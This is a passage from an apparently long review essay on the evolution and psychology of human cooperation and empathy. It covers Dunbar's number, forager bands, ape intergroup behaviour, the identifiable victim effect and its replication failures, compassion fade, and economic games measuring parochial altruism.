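Some researchers doubt that group size drove brain size at all, and find that diet predicts brain size better. Dunbar replies that diet limits how large a brain an animal can grow, and that the brain limits the size of the group. He still defends the link in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), connecting brain growth to species that rely on large groups for protection against predators. Even if he is right about how primate brains evolved, the figure for human group size could be 70 or 300.

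### Limited relationships and limited cooperation

The claim that people keep up a limited number of relationships does not depend on the primate data, because time and attention are scarce, and studies of phone calls and online contacts also find that people concentrate on a few others. *Social Physics* (2026), a survey of research on social networks, treats this broad finding as robust, but considers it unsettled how large the layers of contacts are and whether they are universal. Li, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reflecting on Dunbar’s numbers*, asked 906 people how they divided their energy among their closest 5, 15 and 150 contacts, and found wide differences. Their survey cannot test Dunbar's number itself, because the researchers explained it to participants and supplied the three circles.

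Much of Dunbar's own evidence counts against the separate claim that groups cannot cooperate beyond 150 people. His best-known example is the Hutterites, a religious group who farm communally in North America and divide a community when it reaches about 150. They say that peer pressure alone cannot control behaviour in a larger community. They could keep it together with a police force, but they prefer to split. The anthropologist Anthony Forge likewise concluded that New Guinea settlements of more than about 150 people needed formal roles to stay together. Raoul Naroll compared 30 societies and estimated that communities needed officials with authority once a society's largest settlement reached about 500 people.

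These cases suggest that people start to need institutions above a certain group size, but can still cooperate in larger groups. Armies, for example, combine companies of 100 to 200 soldiers, their smallest independent units, into divisions of about 15,000.

Confusing the two claims can lead to odd decisions. Lindenfors and colleagues report that the Swedish Tax Authority restructured its offices to keep them within 150 people. They point out that this implies the staff have no family or friends outside work. If 150 is a limit on personal relationships, colleagues account for only some of the 150.

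### Who lives in a forager band

Witoszek's version of the mismatch hypothesis assumes that human social capacities evolved in face-to-face groups of 50 to 150 people. Others think the groups were even smaller and made up mainly of relatives. Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011) tested that view in *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure*, using records of who lived with whom in 32 present-day foraging societies (5,067 people). The average person lived in a small band of about 28 adults, but most members of a band were genetically unrelated. Either sex might stay in the band of their birth or leave it, and adult brothers and sisters often lived together.

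Hamilton's rule is a poor explanation for cooperation within forager bands, since help given to a neighbour would usually go to a non-relative. One proposed reason that bands mix relatives and non-relatives is that husbands and wives have an equal say in where they live. Dyble, Salali and colleagues (2015) explored this with a computer model in *Sex equality can explain the unique social structure of hunter-gatherer bands*. If each partner wants to live near their own kin and neither always prevails, no family can fill a camp with its relatives.

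The bands were also open to one another. In *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014), Hill, Wood and colleagues asked Ache foragers in Paraguay and Hadza foragers in Tanzania about their contact with randomly chosen adults of the same sex from across their region. Among the Ache, about 90% of pairs had camped together, talked and shared meat at least once over an average of 11 years. Among the Hadza, 30% to 40% had done so over seven years. Hill and colleagues estimate that a man in either society would see more than 300 other men make tools in his lifetime, while a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males. Shared rituals predicted contact better than kinship did.

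The Ache interviewed in 2009 and 2010 were recalling events from before 1970, though earlier checks had found such memories reliable. A bigger uncertainty is whether living foragers resemble ancestral ones. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, a study of foragers in the Philippines, found low relatedness, similar to that among the Ache and Hadza. It also warns that present-day foragers may occupy land that farmers did not want. Studies of mobile foragers also leave out settled ones, who often had more inequality and more complex politics.

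### Large-scale cooperation among foragers

Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* (2022), reject the idea that modern people cooperate with strangers as a side effect of instincts that evolved in bands of 20 or 30. Their evidence also counts against the mismatch hypothesis about government, which likewise assumes that ancestral cooperation was small in scale.

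Boyd and Richerson collected cases of mobile foragers working together in large numbers. In 1771 a traveller in northern Canada saw between 350 and 600 people using long lines of markers to drive caribou towards hunters. In California, the Yurok built a weir across the Klamath River every spring to catch salmon. Several hundred men cut the timber and about 70 built the weir. In Australia, 800 to 1,000 people gathered at the best eel-fishing sites. William Buckley, an escaped convict who lived with Aboriginal people for over thirty years, described an attack by 300 men.

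Some of the archaeological headcounts depend heavily on their assumptions. One method estimates the workforce from the length of the fences around traps for pronghorn, an antelope-like animal. For 43 traps in Nevada, it gives an average of 143 people, assuming they built each trap in one twelve-hour day. If they took a week, about twenty people would have been enough.

Boyd and Richerson say their cases are not a random sample, because they looked where they expected to find evidence. The cases can show that foragers were able to cooperate in groups of hundreds, but not how often they did. Nearly all the cases with headcounts date from the last 12,000 years, too late to have done much to shape human psychology. Archaeologists have found the remains of mass kills from earlier periods, such as bison in a Spanish cave from about 400,000 years ago. These suggest group hunting, but nobody knows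 how many people took part.

A hunt with hundreds of people also differs from cooperation among anonymous citizens. The Ache and Hadza interviews suggest that many members of a foraging tribe would have met each other. Participants might also benefit directly. In the Congo Basin, where all the members of a net hunt came from one band, people kept the animals caught in their own nets. A state of five million also has ten thousand times as many people as a hunt of 500.

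Still, the examples make it hard to argue that human cooperation is naturally limited to groups the size of a band or clan. Glowacki and Lew-Levy (2022), in *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation*, attribute cooperation beyond that size to social norms, exchange partnerships, reputation and customs for sharing risk, none of which requires a central authority.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

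Choi and Bowles's simulation linked generosity within groups to hostility between them. Chimpanzees seem to fit this pattern. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of field studies and reports that most populations patrol their borders and sometimes kill neighbours. Patrols travel silently and stay close together. When researchers played recordings of an unfamiliar male's call, chimpanzees approached only if their party included at least three adult males. Such experiments and mathematical models suggest that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber their opponents by about 1.5 to 1.

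Lemoine and colleagues call this behaviour "parochial cooperation" instead of parochial altruism, because they know of no evidence that chimpanzees sacrifice themselves for the group. Killings are more common where there are more adult males and the population is denser. Observers have recorded no killings between groups at Fongoli in Senegal, where a sparse population may rarely meet its neighbours, or at Bossou in Guinea, where human settlements surround the only community. Density does not fully explain these differences, since killings at Taï in Ivory Coast were rare even when the population there was larger.

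Bonobos, by contrast, often mingle with members of other groups, and some share food with them. Bakic-Pawlak and Wigby, in *The Origins of Human Cooperation Through Intergroup Relations and Their Mechanisms*, describe a 2023 study in which Samuni and Surbeck observed 28 pairs sharing food across group boundaries. Only four of the pairs reciprocated, and few of the animals studied were close relatives. Repayment may have come later or in another form, but the sharing shows that bonobos can be generous to outsiders without an obvious immediate return.

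Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to humans, because their shared lineage split from the human one some five to seven million years ago, before the two species separated from each other. A researcher might infer a hostile common ancestor from chimpanzees alone, or a tolerant one from bonobos alone. Lemoine and colleagues conclude that the prerequisites of human parochial altruism were probably present in the common ancestor. But comparing the two living species cannot show whether the ancestor was hostile and bonobos became tolerant, the ancestor was tolerant and chimpanzees became hostile, or the ancestor adjusted to local conditions, as some chimpanzees seem to. Even the biology may differ, since Bakic-Pawlak and Wigby report that the hormone oxytocin is crucial to relations between groups in chimpanzees but not in bonobos.

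Traits that both species share are a safer guide to the ancestor. Both live in communities that split into smaller parties and rejoin, and unrelated adults cooperate in both. Human ancestors may therefore have begun with some ability to work with non-relatives, whatever their attitude to outsiders.

Neither ape's behavior can show how cooperation grew beyond groups whose members all know one another. According to *Human group size puzzle*, chimpanzee groups reach at most about 200 members, even during violence between groups. Only some of those members fight, while people can enlarge a joint hunt or a war party. Human attackers also accept risks that chimpanzees avoid. Bakic-Pawlak and Wigby attribute this to culture, because human societies reward those who fight and punish those who hold back.

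## Experiments on whom people feel for and how many

Psychologists have tested in the laboratory how much less people today feel for outsiders than for their own group, and whether their feeling keeps pace with the number of people suffering. Evolutionary models and studies of apes cannot answer either question. The evidence for a gap between groups has held up better than the best-known findings about the number of victims.

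### Empathy across group lines

Brain scans can measure empathy without relying on what people will admit. Two brain regions, the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, respond both when people feel pain and when they see someone else in pain. In *Do You Feel My Pain?*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2009) scanned 17 Chinese and 16 white students as they watched videos of a needle or a cotton swab touching Chinese and white faces. According to *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, a needle in a face of the viewer's own race increased activity in both regions, while a needle in a face of the other race produced no increase in the anterior cingulate. As *Interactions between oxytocin receptor gene and intergroup relationship on empathic neural responses* notes, both Chinese and white students showed the bias, so the cause cannot be that one set of videos was more upsetting.

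An experiment with 33 people has a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people vary), but will miss a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation about four times in five. A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies, has established which brain regions respond to another's pain, but not how much weaker the response is for out-groups. A weaker response also does not necessarily mean less concern. *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group* cites evidence that people with stronger responses in these regions give up more to help others, but the acupuncturists in Decety's study had weak responses and ordinary empathy scores.

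It is unclear whether the bias concerns race itself or group membership in general. In *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain*, Contreras-Huerta, Baker and colleagues (2013) assigned people to two arbitrary teams, each with both Chinese and white members. Participants came to prefer their own team on other tests, but their brains still responded more to the pain of people of their own race, and no more to the pain of teammates than to that of the other team. *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group* reports that arbitrary teams did change the response. Contact may also matter, since a 2015 study by Cao, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues found less racial bias in people who had more contact with the other race.

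Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured a response to race itself, because ancestral foragers travelled on foot and would seldom have met anyone who looked as different from them as Chinese and white people do from each other. Evolution might have produced a broader tendency to respond more strongly to familiar or allied people, which would look like racial bias in anyone who grew up mostly among one race. But growing up mostly among one race could also make the faces of other races harder to read, even without that tendency.

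Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe studied groups with real grievances in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* (2017), surveying Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. They measured empathy for the in-group and the out-group separately, along with trait empathic concern, the general tendency to feel concern for others. In all three settings, people with more empathy for the out-group were more willing to help its members and less willing to accept harm to them. People with more empathy for their own group showed the opposite pattern. Both results remained after controlling for trait empathic concern.

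A simple calculation shows why the gap may predict behaviour better than overall empathy. Suppose that sheltering a refugee costs a citizen 1 unit of welfare and gives the refugee 2. Three people weigh gains and losses to citizens and refugees as follows:

| Person | Weight on a citizen | Weight on a refugee | Weighted cost | Weighted benefit | Supports shelter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool but impartial | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
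| Warm but parochial | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| The same person after empathy training | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | No |

The warm person cares twice as much about refugees as the cool one does, and would score far higher on a test of general empathy, but opposes the shelter because the burden on citizens weighs more. Training that raises concern for both groups by half leaves the decision unchanged. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist Anna Maria Behler similarly argues that programmes to increase empathy often teach it in general without addressing the gap. When people with strong prejudices take an outsider's perspective, they may also feel too little for their attitudes to change.

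Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020), in *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization*, found that Americans with more empathic concern were more polarized in their feelings about the two main parties. This fits the example, but neither finding shows that empathy causes the behaviour. Hungarians who want to keep refugees out for other reasons may avoid feeling for them, so hostility may widen the empathy gap as well as result from it.

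Greek resentment of Germans in recent years owes much to the euro debt crisis, so politics helped decide who the rivals were, even if people have evolved a readiness to take sides. Economic games address the separate question of whether people also favour their own group when they divide money.

### One victim or many

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to a specific person than to people known only as a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested it on a university campus in Pennsylvania. They paid people $5 in one-dollar bills for filling in a survey about technology, then handed them a letter inviting them to donate any of it to Save the Children. One version of the letter described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and said that donations would go to her. The other gave statistics, such as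 that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food.

In the first experiment, with 121 participants, half read a short lesson before the letter, explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. In the fourth, with 165 participants, some began by doing arithmetic and others by describing their feelings about words such as "baby". The average donations were:

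| Experiment | Before the letter | Donation after reading about Rokia | Donation after reading statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| First | Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Fourth | Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Fourth | Arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The lesson and the arithmetic reduced donations for Rokia without significantly increasing donations for the millions. In another experiment, 159 participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, $1.14 after reading statistics and $1.43 after reading both. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for an individual but cannot create it for people presented as statistics.

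The letters differed in more than one way, however. Rokia's letter included a name and a photograph, and it described a single person whom a gift could visibly help. Small and colleagues noted that people also respond to the proportion of victims they can help, and saving one girl out of one seems like solving the whole problem. Participants' ratings of their reactions, including how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, did not differ significantly between the letters. The study therefore provides clearer evidence that the letters affected donations than that emotion caused the effect.

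Maier and colleagues repeated the test in a study published in 2024. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists it as a failed replication. Whether the victim was identifiable explained essentially none of the variation in donations (the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval was about 0.3%), compared with about 6% in the first experiment by Small and colleagues.

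Maier and colleagues also re-examined an earlier meta-analysis of 41 results, which had found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving. The three largest studies had found almost no effect. Correcting for publication bias, which arises because journals print positive results more readily, lowered the estimated correlation to 0.002. In the experiments by Small and colleagues, the original difference was $1.66 and donations had a standard deviation of about $2. With that standard deviation, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 20 cents, and one of 0.002 to less than a cent.

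Other recent evidence suggests that the average effect is close to zero. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a review by René Bekkers and colleagues, which reports that the effect failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study accepted by a journal before its results are known. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that pictures and stories of a child made people feel more but did not make them willing to give more. Some studies still find an effect under particular conditions. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that identified victims received more only when donors were in a negative mood.

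Compassion fade, sometimes called the collapse of compassion, is a related claim about how people respond as the number in need grows. The John Templeton Foundation's *The paradox of our collapsing compassion* compares it to a line on a graph that levels off and then dips as need grows. Levelling off and dipping are different findings. If people give $3 whether one child or eight need help, the number has not affected their giving, and each of the eight children gets about 38 cents. If people give less in total to eight children than to one, the larger number has made them less generous.

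Some of the evidence for the dip in compassion comes from *The identified victim effect* (2005), in which Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov described either one sick child or a group of eight. Saving the one child cost the same as saving all eight. Adding names, ages and pictures increased donations to the single child but had essentially no effect on donations to the group. *Compassion Fade* (2014), by Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, reported that compassion may decline as soon as there is a second victim.

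Researchers repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 American adults, asking how much of a $5 payment they would hypothetically give. Donations averaged about $3, whether the appeal concerned one child or eight and whether or not it identified them. Many participants offered the full $5, which may have hidden some differences. But participants did favour their in-group, offering about a quarter of a standard deviation less to children with Russian names and nationality than to children with American ones.

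*Helping one or helping many?* (2019), a meta-analysis covering 13,259 participants, found that people offered and gave less help as the number of victims grew. They also expected to feel less satisfaction from helping and thought their help would achieve less. But the number of victims had no significant effect on empathic concern. This suggests that large numbers discourage people partly by making their help seem futile, even when they feel as much concern. Such meta-analyses rely heavily on published results, so they may overstate how much helping falls.

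Outside the laboratory, the pattern may reverse. *Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) analysed donations on GoFundMe, a website where people raise money for individuals or groups, and found that appeals for larger groups raised more. An abstract of the published version reports that the amount rose more and more slowly as groups grew. Numbers may matter more to visitors to the site because they can compare appeals, while participants in most experiments see only one. The choice of question can also change how people respond to numbers. Bekkers and colleagues found good support for "unit asking", in which a charity asks what a donor would give to one child before asking about the whole group.

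### Limited capacity or unwillingness

If feeling does fail to keep up with numbers, one explanation is that the human capacity for sympathy appears limited, as Västfjäll and colleagues say. They suggest that attention is part of the reason, because people see an individual as a coherent whole and think about that person in more detail than they would about a group. They also reversed the fading of compassion by describing several victims as more of a unit, which suggests that the limit depends on how people mentally group the victims as well as on how many there are.

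An alternative explanation is that people could feel more empathy but avoid it. Zaki (2014), in *Empathy: A Motivated Account*, argued that people approach or avoid empathy depending on their goals. They may avoid it because it hurts, could oblige them to give money, or would make a rival harder to beat. They can avoid it by staying away from situations that evoke it, looking elsewhere, or telling themselves that the suffering is less serious. This could also explain some of the gap between empathy for in-group and out-group members, since people competing with an out-group have a reason not to feel for its members.

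Cameron and Payne (2011) tested the two explanations against each other in *Escaping Affect*. They showed students either one child or eight from Darfur, a war-torn region of Sudan. In a preliminary study, 61 students judged eight children more costly to help than one. In the first main experiment, Cameron and Payne told half of the 120 participants to expect a question about donating. These participants felt slightly but not significantly less compassion for eight children than for one, while the rest felt significantly more for eight. This difference is evidence against a fixed emotional limit, which would not depend on whether people expected to be asked for money.

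In a second experiment, 60 students moved a slider to show how upset they felt during a minute of looking at one, four or eight children. Only those who were good at controlling their emotions felt significantly less for larger numbers of children. They seem to have prevented their feeling for the larger groups from developing, since it did not rise and then fall. In a third experiment, 112 students followed instructions either to stay detached or to let themselves feel. The detached students became more upset over the minute about one child but not about eight. Among students who let themselves feel, distress rose at a similar rate for one child and for eight.

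These results weakly favour avoidance. The samples were small, and several of the decisive comparisons only just reached statistical significance. In the third experiment, students who saw eight children did not report significantly less emotion when told to stay detached than when told to feel. In the second, people who were good at controlling their emotions felt slightly more on average than the others, which fits poorly with the theory that they suppress compassion. Other researchers have also since struggled to reproduce the drop in compassion that Cameron and Payne were trying to explain.

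Later work suggests that people find empathy hard and tend to avoid it even when nobody asks them for money. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) had people choose repeatedly between describing a person in a photograph and trying to feel what that person felt. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose the empathy task only about 35% of the time. They rated it as more effortful and unpleasant than describing, and themselves as worse at it. When the researchers raised people's confidence in their ability to empathise, the avoidance disappeared.

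*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues, 2020) combined experiments in which people learned about someone in distress. Telling people to remain objective reduced their empathic concern, but telling them to imagine the other person's point of view did not raise it significantly above its level without instructions. People therefore seem to feel concern by default and to be able to suppress it. This supports the avoidance explanation, though the lack of an increase suggests that people may already feel about as much concern as they can for a single person in front of them.

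The two explanations are compatible. Empathy may take effort because attention is limited, and nobody could think separately about each of 11 million hungry people. But people seem to stop well short of that limit, and how soon they stop depends on cost and confidence. If avoidance explains much of the shortfall, experiments that end with a request for money will understate the compassion people can feel for many victims.

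Evolution could have produced either a limited capacity for empathy or a tendency to avoid burdensome feelings, so finding out which one people have would not show whether it is inherited. Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers and measured present psychology. Comparisons between cultures are better evidence about evolution, although children also learn their culture. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, asked Bedouin and Western Israelis about either one child or eight children who needed an expensive medicine. Collectivists, who emphasise the ties between people, were more likely to give similar amounts to the single child and the group. If the preference for one victim is stronger in some cultures than in others, it cannot be a fixed human response to numbers, but it could still come from an inherited tendency that culture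 strengthens or weakens.

### Competing news and disaster relief

News reports often determine which victims people hear about and for how long. The 2015 photograph of Aylan Kurdi, a drowned Syrian boy, moved many people who had seemed indifferent to years of reports about the death toll in Syria, but their concern faded fairly quickly. Loewenstein and Small (2007) suggest in *The scarecrow and the tin man* that the flood of donations after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami may have drawn money away from victims of an earthquake in Pakistan the following year. Such cases cannot show what would have happened if the news had been different.

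In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg estimated how news coverage affects government aid, using about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more relief, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used a natural experiment, in which outside events change one factor more or less at random. Television news has limited time, and events such as the Olympic Games take up some of it without affecting how many people a flood has killed or left homeless.

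When other stories filled the news, disasters received less coverage and were less likely to receive US relief. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief, and a disaster on the days with the most competing news needed six times as many as one on the days with the least. Eisensee and Strömberg concluded that news coverage itself influenced the government's decisions, since the Olympics had no other plausible connection with who received relief.

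The study did not measure feelings. Coverage may have led officials to sympathise with the victims, put them under pressure from voters, or informed them of the disaster. The result also does not show that people had used up their compassion on other victims, because much of the competing news was about sport. The clearest shortage was of time on the evening news. Small and colleagues studied individuals with a few dollars to give, but in this study a government with a relief budget and professional staff also responded to something other than need. A rule that tied relief to the number of people affected could reduce this error without requiring officials or voters to feel more sympathy.

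## Games and surveys on favouring one's own group

People may feel more for compatriots than for foreigners and still treat both alike when handing out money. Researchers have tested this with economic games and surveys around the world. Most people favour their own group a little, but how much this varies between societies depends on what the researchers ask.

### Favouring compatriots, friends and family

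In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), Romano, Sutter and colleagues had 18,411 people play the same online game. Each player had 10 units of money to keep or give to a partner, and the researchers doubled whatever the player gave. As in the public goods game, the pair did best if both gave everything, but each player earned more by keeping the money. Players made twelve decisions, each with a new partner who was a compatriot, a foreigner or someone of unstated nationality.

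On average, players gave away about 41% of their money. They gave more to compatriots than to others in all 42 nations, and the gap was statistically significant in 39. It averaged 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. Estimates ran from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, though with about 400 players in most nations, some of that range is chance. The gap varied far more between people of the same nation (a standard deviation of 1.25) than between nations (0.13). Since variance is the standard deviation squared, only about 1% of the variance in the gap was between nations.

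The rule of law, effective government, religion, kinship norms and past exposure to disease all failed to predict the size of the gap. Most players made hypothetical choices, but in Brazil, India and Poland, Romano and colleagues paid a random subset of players real money, which made no significant difference.

Reputation did not explain the gap either. In half the decisions, players knew that the researchers would publish their choices under a pseudonym. They gave more when their choices were public, but to compatriots and others alike. However, they expected compatriots to give more in return, so part of the gap may reflect trust instead of greater concern for them.

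In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) studied how people would divide money when they could expect nothing in return. Interviewers asked roughly 64,000 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone, to imagine dividing $1,000 between two people with the same standard of living. One was a relative, friend, neighbour or member of the respondent's religion or ethnic group, and the other was a stranger from the same country. In another question, the two people were a stranger from the respondent's country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

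Respondents gave, on average, about 63% of the money to the person closer to them. They split it equally in half of all decisions and gave the closer person everything in 15%. About a quarter of respondents split the money equally every time. Favouritism was strongest towards family and weaker towards people of the same religion or ethnic group.

These splits imply how much weight people give to a stranger. Suppose an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice as much money. Then a person who divides the money 63 to 37 in a friend's favour gives the stranger about 0.59 times as much weight as the friend, and would accept a loss to the friend if the stranger gained more than about 1.7 times as much. An equal split shows that the two weights are the same, but not that they are large. The cool but impartial person in the earlier refugee example would also split the money equally.

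The average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Country of residence accounted for 8.4% of the variance between respondents, far more than in the game, perhaps partly because the survey covered family and friends as well as nationality. Countries also rank differently in the two studies. Pakistan, for example, was among the least universalist countries in the survey, but the gap there was only 0.11 standard deviations in the game.

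Stated generosity is a weak guide to behaviour. Respondents who said they would give the stranger half were only 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than those who said they would give nothing. Some respondents also seem to have given their answers the wrong way round, so Cappelen and colleagues reversed the answers of 6.8% of the sample. Most of their results are similar without this correction.

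### Measuring generosity and bias separately

In Choi and Bowles's simulation, war favoured people who were both generous to their own group and hostile to outsiders. Testing this requires separate measures of generosity and bias. Many earlier studies compared how much a player gave up for an in-group member and for an out-group member, but a completely selfish player gives nothing to either and so looks unbiased.

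Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, used two sets of choices instead. To measure altruism, they had people divide money between themselves and an unknown member of their own group. To measure parochialism, they had people divide money between an in-group member and an out-group member, with nothing for themselves. They ran five studies with 1,121 people and collected 2,156 pairs of scores, because some people took the tests more than once. Four combinations made up 94% of these observations:

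| | Universalist | Weakly parochial |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial (gives weight to another's payoff as well as their own) | 43% | 14% |
| Individualistic (mainly maximises their own payoff) | 8% | 29% |

Weakly parochial people favour their own group but do not give up its money to make the other group worse off. The percentages cannot be generalised to all people, because the participants were German students and football fans, Americans recruited online and members of one Ethiopian society.

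In four of the five studies, more generous people also tended to be less biased, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. This fits poorly with the idea that generosity and parochialism go together. *An experiment on individual 'parochial altruism'* (Corr, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues, 2015) had already found that generosity towards fellow group members did not predict bias. However, it measured bias as the difference between how players treated the two groups, the kind of measure Böhm and colleagues criticise.

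Generosity and parochialism both help to predict who will take part in a conflict. Böhm and colleagues recruited 193 supporters of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, rival German football clubs, and set teams of three against each other. Players could keep their money or pay it into a pool that benefited their own team and cost the rivals money. More generous fans and more parochial fans both paid in more, although the two traits, age and gender together explained only 12% of the variation. Players could not help their team without hurting the other, so a generous fan with no ill will towards the rivals might also have paid.

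In a study of 425 American Democrats and Republicans, Böhm and colleagues added a pool that helped a player's own side without affecting the other. Generous people paid more into both this pool and the one that harmed the other side. Parochial people paid more into the harmful pool and less into the harmless one. The two traits explained 21% of the variation in harmless contributions. They explained only 4% of the variation in harmful ones, even with age and gender included.

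Choi and Bowles's theory also implies that conflict should make people more generous to their own group and more parochial. Böhm and colleagues tested this among the Nyangatom, a small society in Ethiopia that often fights its neighbours. They compared 61 people living near hostile groups with 50 living several days' walk away. In the previous six months, 54% of the first group and 16% of the second had been involved in violent conflict. Those living near hostile groups were more generous to other Nyangatom by 0.40 standard deviations, but no more parochial. Nearly everyone in both places was weakly parochial towards the enemy group that the researchers named, so there was little room for the two groups to differ.

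In the United States the pattern was reversed. Böhm and colleagues asked 236 people how much conflict they saw between groups such as Christians and Muslims, or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters. Each then made choices about the pairs they had rated highest and lowest for conflict. They were slightly more parochial in the high-conflict pair, by 0.14 standard deviations, but no more generous to their own side.

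The American result means that the same person can be parochial towards one out-group and less so towards another. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, an individual is either hostile to all outsiders or tolerant of them all. Conflict may still shape people's preferences, but a realistic model would have to let hostility depend on the rival group. The evidence for an effect of conflict is also limited, because the researchers could not assign people to war or peace at random. For instance, generous Nyangatom may be more willing to join a fight in the first place.

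### Perceived need

Apparent group bias may partly reflect beliefs about who needs the money. The survey by Cappelen and colleagues avoided this problem by telling respondents that both recipients lived equally well, but people usually have to judge need for themselves. Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, studied two rural communities in Colombia, one on the coast and one inland, where Afrocolombians live alongside a smaller number of Emberá, an Indigenous people.

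The 230 players looked at photographs of the adults in their community and played three games for real money. In a giving game, they could keep coins or give them to the people pictured. In a taking game, each photograph came with a coin that the player could take or leave. In the third game, players could pay 1,000 pesos to reduce another person's winnings by 4,000.

On the coast, Afrocolombians left coins for the Emberá at least as readily as for one another. Inland, both groups took more from the other group than from their own. Afrocolombian households were on average about 3.7 times as wealthy as Emberá ones in both communities, but many inland Afrocolombians thought the Emberá were well off, apparently because they generalised from a more prosperous Emberá reserve nearby. Players in both communities said they took from people who could afford it and left coins for those in need. This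 rule seems to have led to generosity on the coast, where both groups agreed on who was poorer, and to favouritism inland, where each group believed itself the needier.

Perceived need does not explain all the bias. In the giving game, both groups in both communities gave more to their own, even after Ross and Pisor accounted for wealth, food insecurity and kinship. The evidence on perceptions came from interviews and informal conversations rather than from measuring each player's perceptions. The groups are also closer in size and power in the inland district, so the two places differ in more than perceptions. Some inland Emberá said they had taken coins from people who had refused them help, which is closer to reciprocity than to a judgement about need.

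### In-group love and out-group hate

*Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) distinguishes "in-group love", or generosity within a group, from "out-group hate", or spite and aggression towards outsiders. Someone who gives $630 to a friend and $370 to a stranger may feel no hostility to the stranger. Romano and colleagues concluded that their players favoured compatriots rather than putting foreigners at a disadvantage, but their game was a weak test of hatred because players could harm a foreigner only by giving less.

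Games with both a harmless and a harmful pool better test whether people want to hurt the other group. A player's own group gains equally from either pool, so the only reason to choose the harmful one is to hurt the other side. *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 20 such experiments in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. People reliably paid into the harmless pool. They also paid into the harmful one, but in smaller amounts and less consistently.

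*Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, a commentary on an earlier experiment by De Dreu and colleagues, interprets such results as weaker goodwill towards the out-group rather than ill will. In that experiment, contributions to the harmful pool varied with how taxing the players' situation was, but players always gave more to the harmless pool. Similarly, in Colombia, players on the coast spent on average only 16% of their stake to reduce other people's winnings, and those inland 9%. Their choice of targets followed no clear ethnic pattern.

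The two motives may also have different causes. Hruschka and Henrich's *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* (2013) cites Elizabeth Cashdan's study of 186 small-scale societies, in which attachment to one's own ethnic group was unrelated to hostility towards others. In-group love seems to depend partly on expecting cooperation in return. De Dreu and colleagues describe an experiment in which American and German children and adults, sorted into arbitrary groups, showed less bias when they expected to work with members of the other group. People also tend to cooperate as little with unidentified strangers as with known outsiders, which suggests that they are wary of unfamiliar people more than they dislike a particular group.

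Hostility seems to depend more on threat. In experiments that De Dreu and colleagues review, people punished out-groups more when those groups could hurt them, and made pre-emptive strikes more out of fear than spite. But defence does not explain all hostility. When players' resources were at risk of being randomly destroyed, groups attacked others more intensely and more successfully. People also sometimes elected leaders who had harmed outsiders. Laboratory players risk only small sums, so these experiments may understate how hostile people become when they fear for their lives or land.

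### Markets, religion and community size

Favouritism is the gap between how people treat insiders and outsiders. Societies can differ in how well people treat strangers in general. Romano and colleagues found that average cooperation varied considerably between nations, even though favouritism varied little. People cooperated more, for instance, in nations where it was easy to form new relationships.

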